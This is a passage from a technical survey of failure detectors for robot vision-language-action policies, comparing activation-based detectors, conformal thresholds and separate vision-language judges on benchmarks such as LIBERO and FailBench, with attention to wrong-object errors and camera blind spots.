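Seligmann and colleagues tested VLA-FAIL on π0.5 and X-VLA, two flow-matching policies. Each policy attempted six real-world tasks: stacking blocks, putting red blocks in a drawer, nesting cups, completing a four-step routine in a toy kitchen, stacking two T-shaped objects, and placing a cup of a named colour in a toy mixer. Each policy made roughly 80 runs per task, with a range of 62 to 235. Some runs used new object positions or colours, or extra objects on the table. Every run continued until the time limit, even after a success, so a detector could not infer failure from the length of a run.

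To score a detector without choosing a threshold, they introduced a measure called AUCPDT, the area under the penalized detection time curve. At a given threshold, each failed run gets the time of its first alarm as a share of the run, or 1 if no alarm comes. The average over failed runs is the penalized detection time (PDT). Each threshold also has a precision $P$, the share of alarms that are correct. After dropping thresholds that are worse than another one on both counts, they sort the rest by precision and compute

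$$\text{AUCPDT} = \sum_{k=2}^{K} (P_k - P_{k-1})\,\text{PDT}_k.$$

The sum starts from the precision of a detector that flags every run as soon as it starts, which equals the share of runs that fail. Suppose half of the runs fail, so the starting precision is 0.5. A medium threshold gives a precision of 0.8 and an average detection time of 0.3, and a strict one gives a precision of 1 and an average detection time of 0.6. The area is $0.3 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.6 = 0.21$, and lower is better.

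The worst possible value is the share of successful runs, which is 0.5 in this example. AUCPDT values are therefore not comparable between tasks with different success rates. X-VLA failed 79% of its runs with the T-shaped objects, so even a useless detector would score 0.21 there. The table gives averages over the six real tasks and over the four sets of LIBERO-Plus, the simulated benchmark with altered cameras, lighting and layouts. ACE and STAC each used 32 samples per step.

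| Test | Worst possible | ACE | STAC | ACC | LLMD | VLA-FAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real tasks, π0.5 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Real tasks, X-VLA | 0.47 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| LIBERO-Plus, π0.5 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| LIBERO-Plus, X-VLA | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.18 |

VLA-FAIL was best or tied for best in three of the four rows, but one of its halves alone usually came close. The case for combining them is that nobody knows in advance which half will work. This is clearer from the share of failures caught at fixed thresholds, which Seligmann and colleagues set with a 5% target for false alarms:

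| Task and policy | Caught by ACC | Caught by LLMD | Caught by either | False alarms (either) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy kitchen, π0.5 | 89% | 1% | 89% | 12% |
| Stacking blocks, π0.5 | 82% | 3% | 82% | 14% |
| Blocks in drawer, X-VLA | 40% | 96% | 96% | 7% |
| Stacking T shapes, π0.5 | 35% | 53% | 66% | 0% |
| Cup in mixer, π0.5 | 17% | 24% | 33% | 0% |

ACC did well where the robot moved rapidly and jerkily after becoming disoriented. LLMD tended to do better where the policy kept repeating the same attempt or fell back on a standard motion that did not fit the scene. Some of the very low figures may be due more to the thresholds than to the scores. There were only 20 calibration runs per task, and with a 5% target the conformal formula then sets the threshold at the highest calibration score. A single successful run with an unusually high score is therefore enough to make the detector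 miss most failures.

The clearest advantage of VLA-FAIL is that it adds little computing time. It increased the time to compute a chunk from 77 to 78 milliseconds for π0.5 and from 136 to 139 milliseconds for X-VLA. The sampling methods were too slow to run live on these policies, so the experimenters applied them to recordings afterwards.

### Unfamiliar scenes that the policy handles well

If the two mugs are on a new tablecloth, the policy may still fetch the red one without trouble, but a novelty detector may raise an alarm because the cloth was not in its training data. A towel of a new colour caused the same kind of false alarm in FAIL-Detect's spill-wiping test.

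In *VLA-Scope*, Zhu, Liu and Liu (2026) ran OpenVLA 1,400 times in simulation under seven kinds of change, such as a new background, a moved camera or a reworded instruction. A perfect detector of unfamiliar conditions would have flagged every run, but more than half of its alarms would have been false because the policy succeeded in 751 of them. Failure rates ranged from 27.5% for changed object layouts to 77.5% for changed cameras.

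Agia and colleagues measured such false alarms in the box-closing task. When they changed the size of the box, the policy still succeeded in 41% of runs. Three detectors that compared images with those from earlier successes flagged every failure, but also every success. STAC, which does not use the scene's appearance, flagged 7% of the successes.

The problem is worse for policies meant to do many tasks, because a new task is itself unfamiliar. Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, tested five novelty detectors on OpenVLA. Balanced accuracy was between 53 and 76% on tasks the detectors were trained on, and between 49 and 64% on other tasks (guessing gives 50%). The accuracy of their version of the Mahalanobis distance fell from 67 to 51%.

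FIPER raises an alarm only when both the novelty score and ACE are high. This is a reasonable way to avoid false alarms from harmless changes such as a new tablecloth, which raises the novelty score but leaves ACE low if the policy's sampled actions still agree. The same rule also prevents an alarm when an unfamiliar scene leads the policy to a wrong plan that all its samples share.

### Why the blue mug can pass both tests

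Suppose people at this table have nearly always asked for the blue mug. Someone now asks for the red one, and the arm reaches for the blue one as usual. ACC and STAC stay low because each new chunk continues the previous one, and ACE stays low because all the samples end at the blue handle. The novelty scores also stay low because the table, the light and both mugs are in the training data. FIPER and VLA-FAIL could both go the whole run without raising an alarm.

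Only the combination of this request with this scene is unusual, so a detector that looks only at images cannot detect it. Zhu and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise changed conditions. It flagged 18 of 200 runs with altered instructions when given only the images, and 170 when also given the text. But those instructions had unfamiliar wording, whereas "pick up the red mug" is an ordinary sentence in an ordinary scene. LLMD has a better chance in principle, because the activations it reads can depend on the image and the instruction together. But it reads them just before the policy outputs its actions. If the policy has ignored the request by then, the activations should resemble those of any other reach for the blue mug.

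A policy that wavers between the two mugs gives the detectors more signal. It may plan towards one and then the other, which raises ACC, and its samples may scatter. So these methods can catch a mistake when the policy wavers but miss one it makes consistently. Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, writing that VLA-FAIL can miss failures such as "confidently stopping or ignoring a language instruction".

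Their mixer task is the closest to the mug example, since the instruction names one of two cups by colour. VLA-FAIL caught a third of π0.5's failures there. ACE caught 77%, with false alarms in about 1% of successful runs, so the samples probably scattered more than usual in most of the failed runs, which would be surprising if the arm had settled on the wrong cup. The experimenters made this task harder by moving the mixer and the cups, and they do not separate wrong cups from other failures, so the result is weak evidence of how often a detector would notice the wrong colour.

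## Detectors that read the policy's activations and learn from failed runs

A robot reaching for the blue mug can look the same whether someone asked for the blue mug or the red one. The policy's activations may differ between the two cases, because the network processes the instruction as well as the camera images. The network also computes these activations before the robot carries out each chunk of actions, so they could reveal a problem before the motion does. Several detectors learn to recognise such signs from recorded failures as well as successes, so they need not treat everything unfamiliar as a failure.

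*SAFE* offers some evidence for this idea. It plots π0-FAST's activations on LIBERO-Long so that similar ones lie close together. Activations from failed runs gathered in one region, whatever the task. In one run, the activations stayed outside that region until the robot dropped a pot, then moved into it. But π0-FAST mostly failed on these tasks by losing control, with the arm ending up in odd poses outside the camera's view. Such a pose would probably change the activations even if they held no information about failure itself. On a real arm, where the tasks were more varied, the plot showed no clear separation between failed and successful runs.

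### Scoring a run from its activations

The detector SAFE takes the activations of the policy's last layer, just before the network turns them into action tokens or flow-matching directions. There are many vectors at each time step, for example one per token, and the developers reduce them to a single vector $e_t$, often by averaging. A small network $g$ then gives each moment a number between 0 and 1, and the failure score is the running total:

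$$s_t = \sum_{\tau=1}^{t} p_\tau, \qquad p_\tau = \sigma(g(e_\tau)),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Outputs of 0.1, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.8 give scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 1.6.

For training, each run $i$ has a label $y_i$, which is 1 if the run failed and 0 if it succeeded. The loss is

$$L = \sum_i \Big[\, y_i \sum_t (t - s_t) + (1-y_i)\sum_t s_t \Big].$$

This pushes the scores of failed runs up towards their maximum, $t$, and those of successful runs down towards zero. Nobody has to mark when a run went wrong, which makes the labels cheap. The drawback is that every moment of a failed run counts as a failure, including a perfectly good start. For a failed run of $T$ steps, the loss can be rewritten as

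$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(t-s_t) = \sum_{\tau=1}^{T}(T-\tau+1)(1-p_\tau).$$

In a run of 100 steps, the first step counts 100 times as much in training as the last. Training therefore pushes the detector's output up most strongly at the start of a failed run, when the run may still look like a successful one.

A second version of SAFE uses an LSTM, a network that keeps a memory of earlier steps, and outputs a probability of failure at each step. It trains on the same whole-run labels.

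SAFE was trained on some tasks and tested on others. On LIBERO-Long, for example, the training runs came from seven tasks, and three other tasks were used only for testing. The table gives AUROC for the running-total version. SimplerEnv is a simulator that imitates the scenes of real robot recordings.

| Policy and test | SAFE, training tasks | SAFE, new tasks | Best other method, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
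| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Long | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| π0, LIBERO-Long | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO-Long | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| π0, SimplerEnv | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| π0-FAST, real arm | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.60 |

The last column overstates how well any single alternative did, because a different one came out best in each row. Averaged over the four simulated tests, SAFE scored 0.78 on new tasks and the best single alternative scored 0.74. The real-arm result is much weaker, because SAFE's lead over the runner-up was smaller than the typical variation between task splits. The runner-up simply checked whether the current activations lay closer to stored ones from failed runs or from successful runs.

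SAFE adds less than a millisecond per step, and it often raised an alarm before the point at which a person judged the run to have failed. With π0-FAST on LIBERO-Long, it flagged 40% of the failures right after the first time step. The arm had barely moved by then, so these alarms must have been based on the task or the starting scene. They are useful as forecasts, but forecasting a failure is different from detecting a mistake as it happens.

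### Finding the moment a run goes wrong

If the arm carries the red mug safely for eight seconds and then drops it, SAFE's labels mark all eight seconds as failing. Park and colleagues avoid this in their detector, Hide-and-Seek, which also needs only whole-run labels. It compares a failed run $f$ with a successful run $u$ through their highest scores:

$$L_{\text{inter}} = \max\big(0,\; m - \max_t s_t^{f} + \max_t s_t^{u}\big).$$

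The loss is zero once the failed run's peak exceeds the successful run's peak by the margin $m$. Suppose $m = 1$, the failed run scores 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.6, and the successful run peaks at 0.3. The loss is $1 - 0.7 + 0.3 = 0.6$. Only the two peaks affect the loss, so the low scores at the start of the failed run don't increase it.

A second loss separates the scores before and after the failure begins within the failed run. The method uses the steepest rise in the score, here from 0.2 to 0.7, as a guess at when the failure began. The loss then pushes the average score from that point on to exceed the earlier average by another margin. In the example, the averages are 0.65 and 0.15, so a margin of 0.5 is just met.

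On new tasks in LIBERO-Long, Hide-and-Seek reached a balanced accuracy of 83% for OpenVLA and 89% for π0, compared with 78% and 80% for the running-total version of SAFE. With π0.5 on a real arm, Hide-and-Seek reached 91% on new tasks with cubes and 97% on new kitchen tasks, while SAFE reached 80% and 88%. These figures are far better than SAFE's own real-arm result, possibly because the tasks within each set were more alike. When Park and colleagues trained their network with the whole-run label attached to every moment and changed nothing else, balanced accuracy fell by about 19 percentage points for both policies, so much of the gain comes from how the method treats labels.

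Ma and colleagues had people mark when runs went wrong, but tried to limit how much they had to mark. Their detector, FailureSpot, first trains on rough labels computed from how much the policy's successive plans disagree and how large its movements are. The researchers then select the runs where the detector's outputs have the highest average entropy, meaning they are mostly near 0.5. People mark the failing moments only in these runs, which make up 15% of the total, and the detector trains again.

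On new tasks, FailureSpot's AUROC for single moments was 0.91 with π0 and 0.86 with π0-FAST, compared with 0.77 and 0.82 for SAFE. With OpenVLA, it did no better than SAFE. OpenVLA predicts one action at a time, so FailureSpot has no overlapping plans to compare.

The rough labels were misleading for π0. A detector trained on them alone had an AUROC of 0.31, so it usually scored failing moments as more normal than the others. π0 often failed by repeating the same unsuccessful grasp while its successive plans agreed with one another. Steady motion was therefore a poor sign of success, and the detector needed labelled failures to learn that.

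Two other detectors focus on changed conditions. SAFECAST also trains on altered runs, and VLA-Scope accounts for the kind of change when it scores a run.

These methods are hard to rank because their results depend heavily on the set-up. SAFE's AUROC for OpenVLA on new LIBERO-Long tasks was 0.73 in its own paper but 0.55 in tests by Ma and colleagues, who trained it on three tasks instead of seven.

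### Learning from what comes before the mistake

Podolinsky and colleagues label failed runs in nearly the opposite way. To train their detector, VLA-TuG, they label every moment up to the failure time as failing and leave out everything after it. They argue that activations recorded after a mistake show what a failed run looks like, but an early alarm has to detect the signs that come before the failure.

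They trained and tested it on 3,180 simulated runs. π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 produced 1,000 of these on LIBERO-Long, half of them with objects blocking the outside camera's view. GR00T produced the other 2,180 on 218 tasks from LIBERO-X, a harder benchmark. They also recorded 399 runs on a real robot arm. Google's Gemini model labelled each failed run from video with a failure time and one of ten kinds of failure, for about a cent per run.

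VLA-TuG reads activations from the vision-language part of the policy. It averages them separately for the outside camera, the wrist camera and the instruction, which gives three sets of 2,048 numbers. An LSTM processes these over time, outputs a failure score and predicts the kind of failure.

To measure early warning, Podolinsky and colleagues take the share of failures that trigger an alarm no later than the failure time, and average it over false alarm rates from 0 to 40%. A perfect detector scores 100. One that goes off at random at the start of runs scores 20. The results on new tasks were:

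| Test | VLA-TuG | SAFE, LSTM | SAFE, running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Long, π0.5 | 48 | 35 | 40 |
| LIBERO-Long, GR00T | 47 | 51 | 39 |
| LIBERO-X, new tasks | 40 | 40 | 42 |
| LIBERO-X, new combinations of familiar elements | 47 | 41 | 46 |
| LIBERO-X, new skills | 39 | 30 | 24 |
| Real arm, GR00T | 26 | 25 | 20 |

VLA-TuG clearly outperforms the other detectors when the robot has to use a skill missing from the detector's training data, such as pushing a button. On the real arm, no detector does much better than random alarms. The ranking there also depends on the exact failure times, and moving them one second later puts SAFE's LSTM version ahead.

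The choice of labels mattered most for new skills. VLA-TuG's score fell from 39 to 22 when Podolinsky and colleagues labelled every moment of a failed run as failing, as SAFE does. It fell to 17 when they labelled only the part from shortly before the mistake to the end. These results do not necessarily contradict those of Ma and colleagues, who tested whether a detector can detect that a run is currently failing. A detector that does this well may still raise its alarm too late to prevent the mistake.

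VLA-TuG predicted the kind of failure only a little better than chance. On new LIBERO-X tasks, its prediction was right in 20 to 26% of cases, averaged over seven groups of failures. Always predicting the most common group would score 14%. The right group was among its top three predictions in 56 to 60% of cases.

### How well the error bounds held

Podolinsky and colleagues set the threshold for VLA-TuG with their own procedure, which either meets targets for both false alarms and early detections or returns no threshold. They report that the limit on false alarms held in up to 86% of experiments on new tasks, compared with at most 21% for two standard conformal methods (a constant threshold and a band). All three methods used the same failure score, so the comparison tests the threshold, not the detector. The table shows four of the targets they tried, in 14 experiments on LIBERO-X.

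| False alarms at most / early detections at least | Experiments with a threshold | False alarm limit held | Early detection target held | False alarm limit held, constant threshold | False alarm limit held, band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% / 15% | 7 of 14 | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 | 2 of 14 | 4 of 14 |
| 20% / 35% | 7 of 14 | 5 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 3 of 14 | 3 of 14 |
| 30% / 45% | 7 of 14 | 6 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 0 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
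| 50% / 65% | 10 of 14 | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 0 of 14 | 0 of 14 |

The 86% is six out of seven experiments. It excludes the other seven, in which the procedure returned no threshold, whereas the conformal methods had to produce a threshold in all 14. The band also reached 29% at the strictest target in the table, above the reported maximum of 21%. At a still stricter limit of 10% false alarms, the new procedure never returned a threshold, while the constant threshold stayed within the limit in half of the experiments.

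The targets in the first row are also weak, because an alarm that went off at random at the start of 15% of runs would meet both. The detector did better in practice, with early alarms in 27% of failures and false alarms in 10% of successes.

Much of the new procedure's advantage seems to come from being more cautious. With its false-alarm limit set to 20%, it produced 15.5% false alarms and 37% early detections on new tasks. The ordinary constant threshold produced 15.6% and 35% when its false-alarm target was set to 10%. A developer who expects unfamiliar tasks could therefore get a similar result by setting the older method's false-alarm target below the rate they can accept, but would get no warning if the detector was too weak.

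### Do the activations add anything?

A detector that predicts failure from activations may be using information that is also available outside the network. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) tested this on recorded drives with VAD, an end-to-end driving planner. One small network predicted failure from 512 activations in VAD's planning stage. Another used 24 numbers available without access to VAD's internals: nine for the car's own motion, three for the driving command and twelve for the planned path. A third used both sets. The table gives AUROC for several definitions of failure.

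| Failure | Activations | Motion, command and path | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path differs from the human driver's by over 2 m on average | 0.868 | 0.924 | 0.917 |
| Over 1 m to the side of the human's path after 3 s | 0.875 | 0.909 | 0.903 |
| Heading differs from the human's by over 10° | 0.910 | 0.922 | 0.925 |
| Touches a road edge that the human avoided | 0.780 | 0.818 | 0.802 |
| Passes within 1 m of another road user | 0.705 | 0.703 | not reported |

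An AUROC of 0.868 is good evidence for reading the planner's activations only if all of the outside information combined scores lower. For failures defined as a large path error or a collision, the activations scored 0.844, higher than the car's motion and command (0.753) or the path and command (0.815). But the motion, command and path together scored 0.900.

The first three definitions compare the planned path with the human's, which could give an advantage to a detector that receives the path. The last two should have given activations their best chance, because they depend on road edges and other road users, which do not appear among the 24 numbers. Activations did no better there. Advani and colleagues found the same pattern in LaneSegNet, a network that draws lane maps from camera images. Its activations predicted large map errors with an AUROC of 0.780, compared with 0.825 for features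 of the finished map and 0.811 for both together.

The planner computes its path from the activations, so the activations must contain the information that went into the path. But a small network has to learn to extract that information, and using the path directly is easier. Reading the activations is worthwhile only if they also contain something useful that the path leaves out. These networks extracted nothing like that, though a more elaborate detector might. The slight drops after adding activations are within the statistical uncertainty, and 512 extra inputs also make overfitting more likely.

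Detectors can also score highly by recognising the situations in which a failure is common. Heading errors are common in turns and rare on straight roads, so the driving command alone reached 0.795 for that failure. On strongly curved paths, all the detectors were close to guessing because they had mostly learned to recognise turns.

For robot arms, the evidence is mixed. ActProbe, which uses only the policy's actions and the instruction, can be roughly compared with SAFE, which reads activations. With π0 as the policy, ActProbe ranked whole runs on new tasks slightly better than SAFE in tests by Ma and colleagues (AUROC 0.70 against 0.68), but it did much worse on single moments (0.55 against 0.77). Podolinsky and colleagues found that ActProbe gave fewer early warnings than either version of SAFE in all five simulated tests on new tasks. Activations therefore seem more useful for timing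 an alarm than for telling afterwards which runs failed.

But ActProbe is a weaker baseline than the one in the driving study, because it does not receive the arm's position or the gripper's state. The robot papers do not report the effect of adding activations to a detector that already receives this information, along with the actions and the instruction. Until someone tests this, the advantage of activations over a good external detector remains unproven for robot arms too.

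Reading the activations might help more with arms than with cars, because a car's speed and planned path already indicate a good deal about whether the path will match a human's. If an arm moves smoothly to the blue mug, a detector can't tell from the path alone whether that was the right mug. It also needs the request and the positions of the mugs, and the activations may contain both.

### The wrong object, smoothly picked up

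None of these detectors has a published detection rate for wrong objects, or for any other single kind of failure. SAFE's developers mostly illustrate visible failures, such as freezing, unstable motion and objects slipping from the gripper. In one example closer to a silent failure, OpenVLA missed its grasp and carried on to the placing movement with an empty gripper, and SAFE raised an alarm on a task it had not trained on. Ma and colleagues describe repeated attempts, standing still and large useless movements as common patterns in failed runs. Park and colleagues show a run in which OpenVLA grasps the wrong object, but it then drops the object and stalls, so the detector had other signs to react to.

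LIBERO-Long, which SAFE, Hide-and-Seek and FailureSpot all rely on heavily, may also produce very few wrong-object failures. When Podolinsky and colleagues sorted failures on it, they found no wrong-object cases among π0.5's 110 failures and about three among GR00T's 169. On their real arm, such cases made up 1.2% of failures. A detector could miss every wrong-object failure in these tests and still score well.

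LIBERO-X is different, because wrong objects account for 37% of GR00T's failures there. Podolinsky and colleagues do not split their detection results by kind of failure, but the totals allow a rough inference. On tasks from its training set, the detector at one threshold raised early alarms in 83% of failures and false alarms in 29% of successes. Other kinds of failure make up 63% of the total. If the test runs had the same mix, at least 20 of the 83 percentage points must come from wrong objects, so the detector caught at least 54% of wrong-object failures. On new tasks, it raised early alarms in 51% of failures and false alarms in 26% of successes, so it could have missed every wrong-object failure there.

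VLA-TuG could have done well on familiar tasks without comparing the object with the request. Its training labels mark a failed run as failing from the first moment, so it can learn which combinations of scene and instruction this policy tends to get wrong. At the table with two mugs, it could learn that requests for the red mug usually fail. An alarm based on that pattern would be useful, but it might also go off when the arm is correctly moving toward the red mug, and it might miss failures with a new pair of objects.

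To recognise the mistake itself, a detector would have to learn that the same reach is correct after one request and wrong after another. The name of the requested object is still readable in the activations at the positions of the instruction's words, and VLA-TuG keeps the instruction separate from the images. But it also averages over each image, which may obscure which mug the hand is approaching. SAFE reads only the last layer, where little of the request may be left, and the same problem may affect VLA-FAIL's novelty score.

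Suitable test runs would be easy to make, because π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 still go for the old object in most runs when only the object named in the instruction is changed. Each such run could be paired with one in which the instruction did name the old object. If a detector gave both runs the same score, it would be reacting to the motion or the scene and not to the mismatch with the instruction.

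## A second model that watches the camera images

Developers can give the instruction and recent camera images to a separate vision-language model, which researchers often call a judge, and ask whether the robot is doing what the instruction calls for. If the instruction names the red mug and the image shows a blue one in the gripper, the two conflict, however smooth the motion was. This method is more direct than using a detector that reads the policy's activations, which may never learn to compare what the hand is reaching for with what was requested. Developers also have to retrain that detector for every new policy, while the same judge can watch different robots because it does not need their policies' activations.

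Chen (2026), in *RoboJev*, describes a recent judge built on an open model with 27 billion parameters. It receives the instruction, ten images spread evenly over the attempt, and the last image from any other cameras. The prompt defines success as completing the instruction by the end of the attempt, so the wrong task counts as a failure. The network then computes a score for each of two possible answers, $z_1$ for "true" and $z_0$ for "false". Apart from two tiny offsets, the probability of success is

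$$p = \frac{e^{z_1/T}}{e^{z_0/T} + e^{z_1/T}},$$

where the constant $T = 0.9$ comes from calibration on separate runs. Scores of 2.0 and 0.2, for example, give a probability of 0.88.

In 2024, Agia and colleagues added a judge to back up STAC, their check for plans that keep changing, and called the combination Sentinel. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* reports that Sentinel caught every failure in the box-closing task, with false alarms in 13% of successful runs. The judge's reasons were not always good. Without an image of the open box from the start of the run, it could not identify the lids and labeled the run a failure only because time had run out.

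### Training on manufactured failures

A general-purpose model can be used as a judge without extra training. Specialised judges are trained on failed runs, which robot data sets rarely contain, so their developers create examples of failure from successful runs.

AHA (Duan and colleagues, 2024) learned from altered runs in a simulator. Six of its seven failure types are errors of motion, such as a slipping grip or a missing rotation, and only one involves the wrong object. *I-FailSense* (Grislain, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) changes the instruction instead of the recording. Pairing a video of a robot lifting a red block with "lift the blue block" turns it into an example of failure. The false instruction comes from the same type of task, so the judge has to detect the colour or the direction of a movement. This method takes almost no effort and produces examples of the mug error.

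On simulated runs, half of which had a mismatched instruction, I-FailSense was right 91% of the time with one camera and 88% with two, compared with 47% and 53% for the model it started from. On real recordings, its best accuracy was 74%, while Qwen2.5-VL, a general model about twice its size, reached 75% without any robot training.

Lin, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *FailSafe*, also teach the judge to correct the motion. Their software shifts or rotates the hand at one stage of a successful simulated run, or freezes the arm for a while. It keeps the example only if the task then fails and a computed correction rescues it. In use, the judge takes over from the policy every ten steps, checks for a failure, and moves the arm if it finds one. Lin and colleagues tested this on three simulated tasks with cubes, with 75 runs per policy:

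| Policy | Success alone | Success with the judge | Average time alone | Average time with the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST | 78.7% | 82.7% | 43.3 s | 47.2 s |
| OpenVLA | 14.7% | 37.3% | 112.1 s | 121.2 s |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 90.7% | 98.7% | 28.8 s | 32.6 s |

π0-FAST gained three successes and OpenVLA gained 17, but in the OpenVLA run that Lin and colleagues illustrate, the arm was nearly frozen at the start, and almost any nudge might have helped. They did not compare the judge's corrections with random ones. FailSafe also cannot yet correct errors about objects, so at best it would help the arm grasp the blue mug more reliably.

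In *Guardian*, Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) combine altered motions and altered instructions in a data set of more than 36,000 examples. For some real recordings, they also replace the last image with the first, so the robot seems to have done nothing. Their judge, also called Guardian, compares images from before and after each subtask and writes out its reasoning before it answers.

### What the judges catch

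Guardian confirmed 91% of successful subtasks but flagged only 76% of failed ones. Its detection rate depended on the type of failure:

| Failure | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| No progress | 96% |
| Imprecise grasp or push | 89% |
| Gripper did not close | 86% |
| Wrong object | 85% |
| Right object, wrong final state or place | 61% |

The 85% figure for wrong objects is encouraging for the mug example, but many of the test failures were generated by the same procedure as the training data. Errors in final position were harder to detect because the action looks complete and only the object's pose is wrong. In one case, Guardian recognised that a pot had moved to the right burner but missed that the pot was above the burner instead of below it. An annotator checked Guardian's written reasoning on 300 examples and found that its answer always followed from its analysis. Depending on the data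 set, 68 to 93% of its mistakes began with a wrong description of the images.

Pacaud and colleagues also let Guardian make a real robot try again. Under normal conditions, successes rose from 34 to 44 of 60 runs. When a person moved objects during the run or replaced one with the wrong object, successes rose from 9 to 38 of 60. The same underlying model without failure training also helped in the disturbed runs, but it reduced successes under normal conditions from 34 to 28 of 60, so a model that cannot tell success from failure well enough can make a working robot worse.

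An independent comparison is less favourable to the specialised judges. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 judges on 2,197 attempts from 14 sources, where three quarters of the failures happened naturally. The best judge was a general model, Gemini 3 Flash, with a balanced accuracy of 77%. Guardian reached 63%, the same as the model it was trained from. Without the two sources that Guardian's developers had built, Guardian scored 60% and the original model 64%. I-FailSense scored 50%, which is no better than guessing.

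Unbalanced tests can hide such weaknesses. RoboFAC, another specialised judge, had a published accuracy of 81% on a test in which 80% of the runs were failures. Navasardyan and colleagues found that it labelled 58 runs as failures in a balanced sample of 60 from the same source.

The newest general models do very well on some recordings. Chen tested several of them and the specialised RoboJev on runs of a low-cost arm, and on runs from other laboratories with various robots. The figures are balanced accuracies:

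| Judge | Low-cost arm, 268 runs | Other laboratories, 459 runs |
|---|---|---|
| RoboJev | 95.2% | 78.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.3% | 77.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 92.8% | 79.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.9% | 73.9% |

RoboJev had seen other recordings of the same arm in training, so its drop is unsurprising. The general models had no such preparation for either set but dropped just as far, so the recordings from the other laboratories are probably harder to judge, perhaps because of the camera's position. The general models also received only four images per run, which may have reduced their accuracy. In a separate set of 200 public robot videos, a human labeller could not determine the outcome of 65, and no judge, human or model, can reliably determine an outcome that the camera did not record.

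Navasardyan and colleagues looked through a sample of the errors and found that judges mostly noticed when a robot took the wrong object or the wrong colour, but mostly missed physical failures, such as a gripper that closed on nothing. This was an informal reading without counts, but the scores are consistent with it. No judge scored above 60% on assembly tasks, where success depends on whether two parts have made contact, a detail that may occupy only a few dozen pixels. Gemini 3 Flash's average accuracy rose by 2.3 percentage points when a model first cropped the images to the relevant region.

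### When the robot's own check reports success

Many robots use a simple automatic check to decide whether a task is finished. A false success is a failed run that passes this check. The failure is silent because the log shows no error, and the run can later enter a training set as an example of a successful one.

In *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?*, Bedi (2026) tested which sensors reveal false successes. A simulated two-armed robot had to either transfer a cube or insert a peg. Bedi varied the objects' positions, angles and friction so that some runs failed, and kept 500 runs per task that a check based on joint data had passed. The simulator's record of the true positions showed that 238 of the cube runs and 159 of the peg runs had failed, mostly because the cube was misplaced or the peg was badly seated.

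Bedi then trained two small classifiers to find these failures. One used 39 statistics about the speeds of the joints. The other used three numbers from the final camera image: the object's horizontal position, its vertical position and its area in pixels. On 150 test runs per task, they caught the following shares of the false successes:

| Task | Joint speeds | Final image |
|---|---|---|
| Cube transfer | 97% | 99% |
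| Peg insertion | 65% | 94% |

The joint speeds would almost certainly reveal less on a real robot, because the simulation had no sensor noise and some differences between good and bad runs were as small as one part in a thousand. The failed cube transfers also changed the load on the arm, which made them ordinary physical failures that a loose check had let through. In the peg task, the scripted controller knew where the peg was and adjusted its path, so the joint speeds partly reflected how far Bedi had moved the peg. The study covers two tasks, one random seed and only one or two kinds of failure per task.

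The camera result is also limited, because the classifier learned from one clean, simulated scene. The result shows that the final image contains the answer, but not that a general judge would find it. The poor results on real assembly in FailBench suggest that it often would not. The mugs are an easier case for a judge, because their colour is visible from the first image.

### Delay

RoboJev takes about 0.26 seconds per verdict on a data-centre graphics card. Guardian takes 0.68 seconds if it answers directly and 4.3 seconds if it first writes out its reasoning, which raises its accuracy on robot actions from 80 to 83%. At 50 commands a second, π0.5 would send 13, 34 or 215 commands before the verdict arrived. A hand moving at 20 centimetres a second would travel 5, 14 or 86 centimetres in that time, so the slowest verdict on a reach would arrive after the grasp.

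That may still be soon enough for the mug, but most of these judges add a further delay. RoboJev's tests and FailBench use finished attempts, and Guardian compares images from before and after a subtask. High accuracy on finished attempts does not show that a judge can recognise a wrong reach halfway through, when the hand might still turn towards the other mug. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) found the same trade-off in about 150 methods for checking robot policies. The fewer resources a verdict takes, and the earlier and more often it comes, the less a good score usually reveals about the task.

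### Blind spots that the judge and the policy share

A second model is most useful if it fails in different situations from the first. FailSafe's judge uses the same camera view as the policy, because a robot may not have a spare camera. If the red mug is hidden behind a jug in that view, neither model can detect it.

Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, measured how much a judge model's verdict can depend on the camera angle. A simulated arm had to place a cube in a tray and let go. In some failed runs, it was still holding the cube above the tray's floor. The judge, a general-purpose model with 27 billion parameters, saw the scene from a low camera in front. It mistook none of 160 such failures for successes when the cube was above the tray's rim, but 148 of 160 when the cube was below the rim, which could hide the gap under the cube.

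Guan and colleagues then had the arm's controller learn from its successful runs. The simulator decided which runs had succeeded, so misleading the judge gave the controller no advantage.

| | Without learning | With learning |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 66.8% | 97.0% |
| Runs that ended with the cube held above the floor | 15.9% | 1.8% |
| Share of those that the judge passed | 31.1% | 50.0% |
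| Such failures passed by the judge, as a share of all runs | 5.0% | 0.9% |

The robot became much more reliable, and fewer failures went unnoticed overall. But the judge missed a larger share of the remaining failures, because more of them were below the rim. More than half of this increase also appeared when the controller learned from all its runs, good and bad, so it came partly from the learning procedure itself. The experiment covers only one judge, one camera and a simple scripted controller, but it is a good reason to retest a judge whenever the policy improves.

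More cameras help only if the judge combines their images correctly. In one FailBench example, grapes appeared to be in the gripper from one angle, but two other views showed them still on the table. The judge received all three views and classified the attempt as a success.

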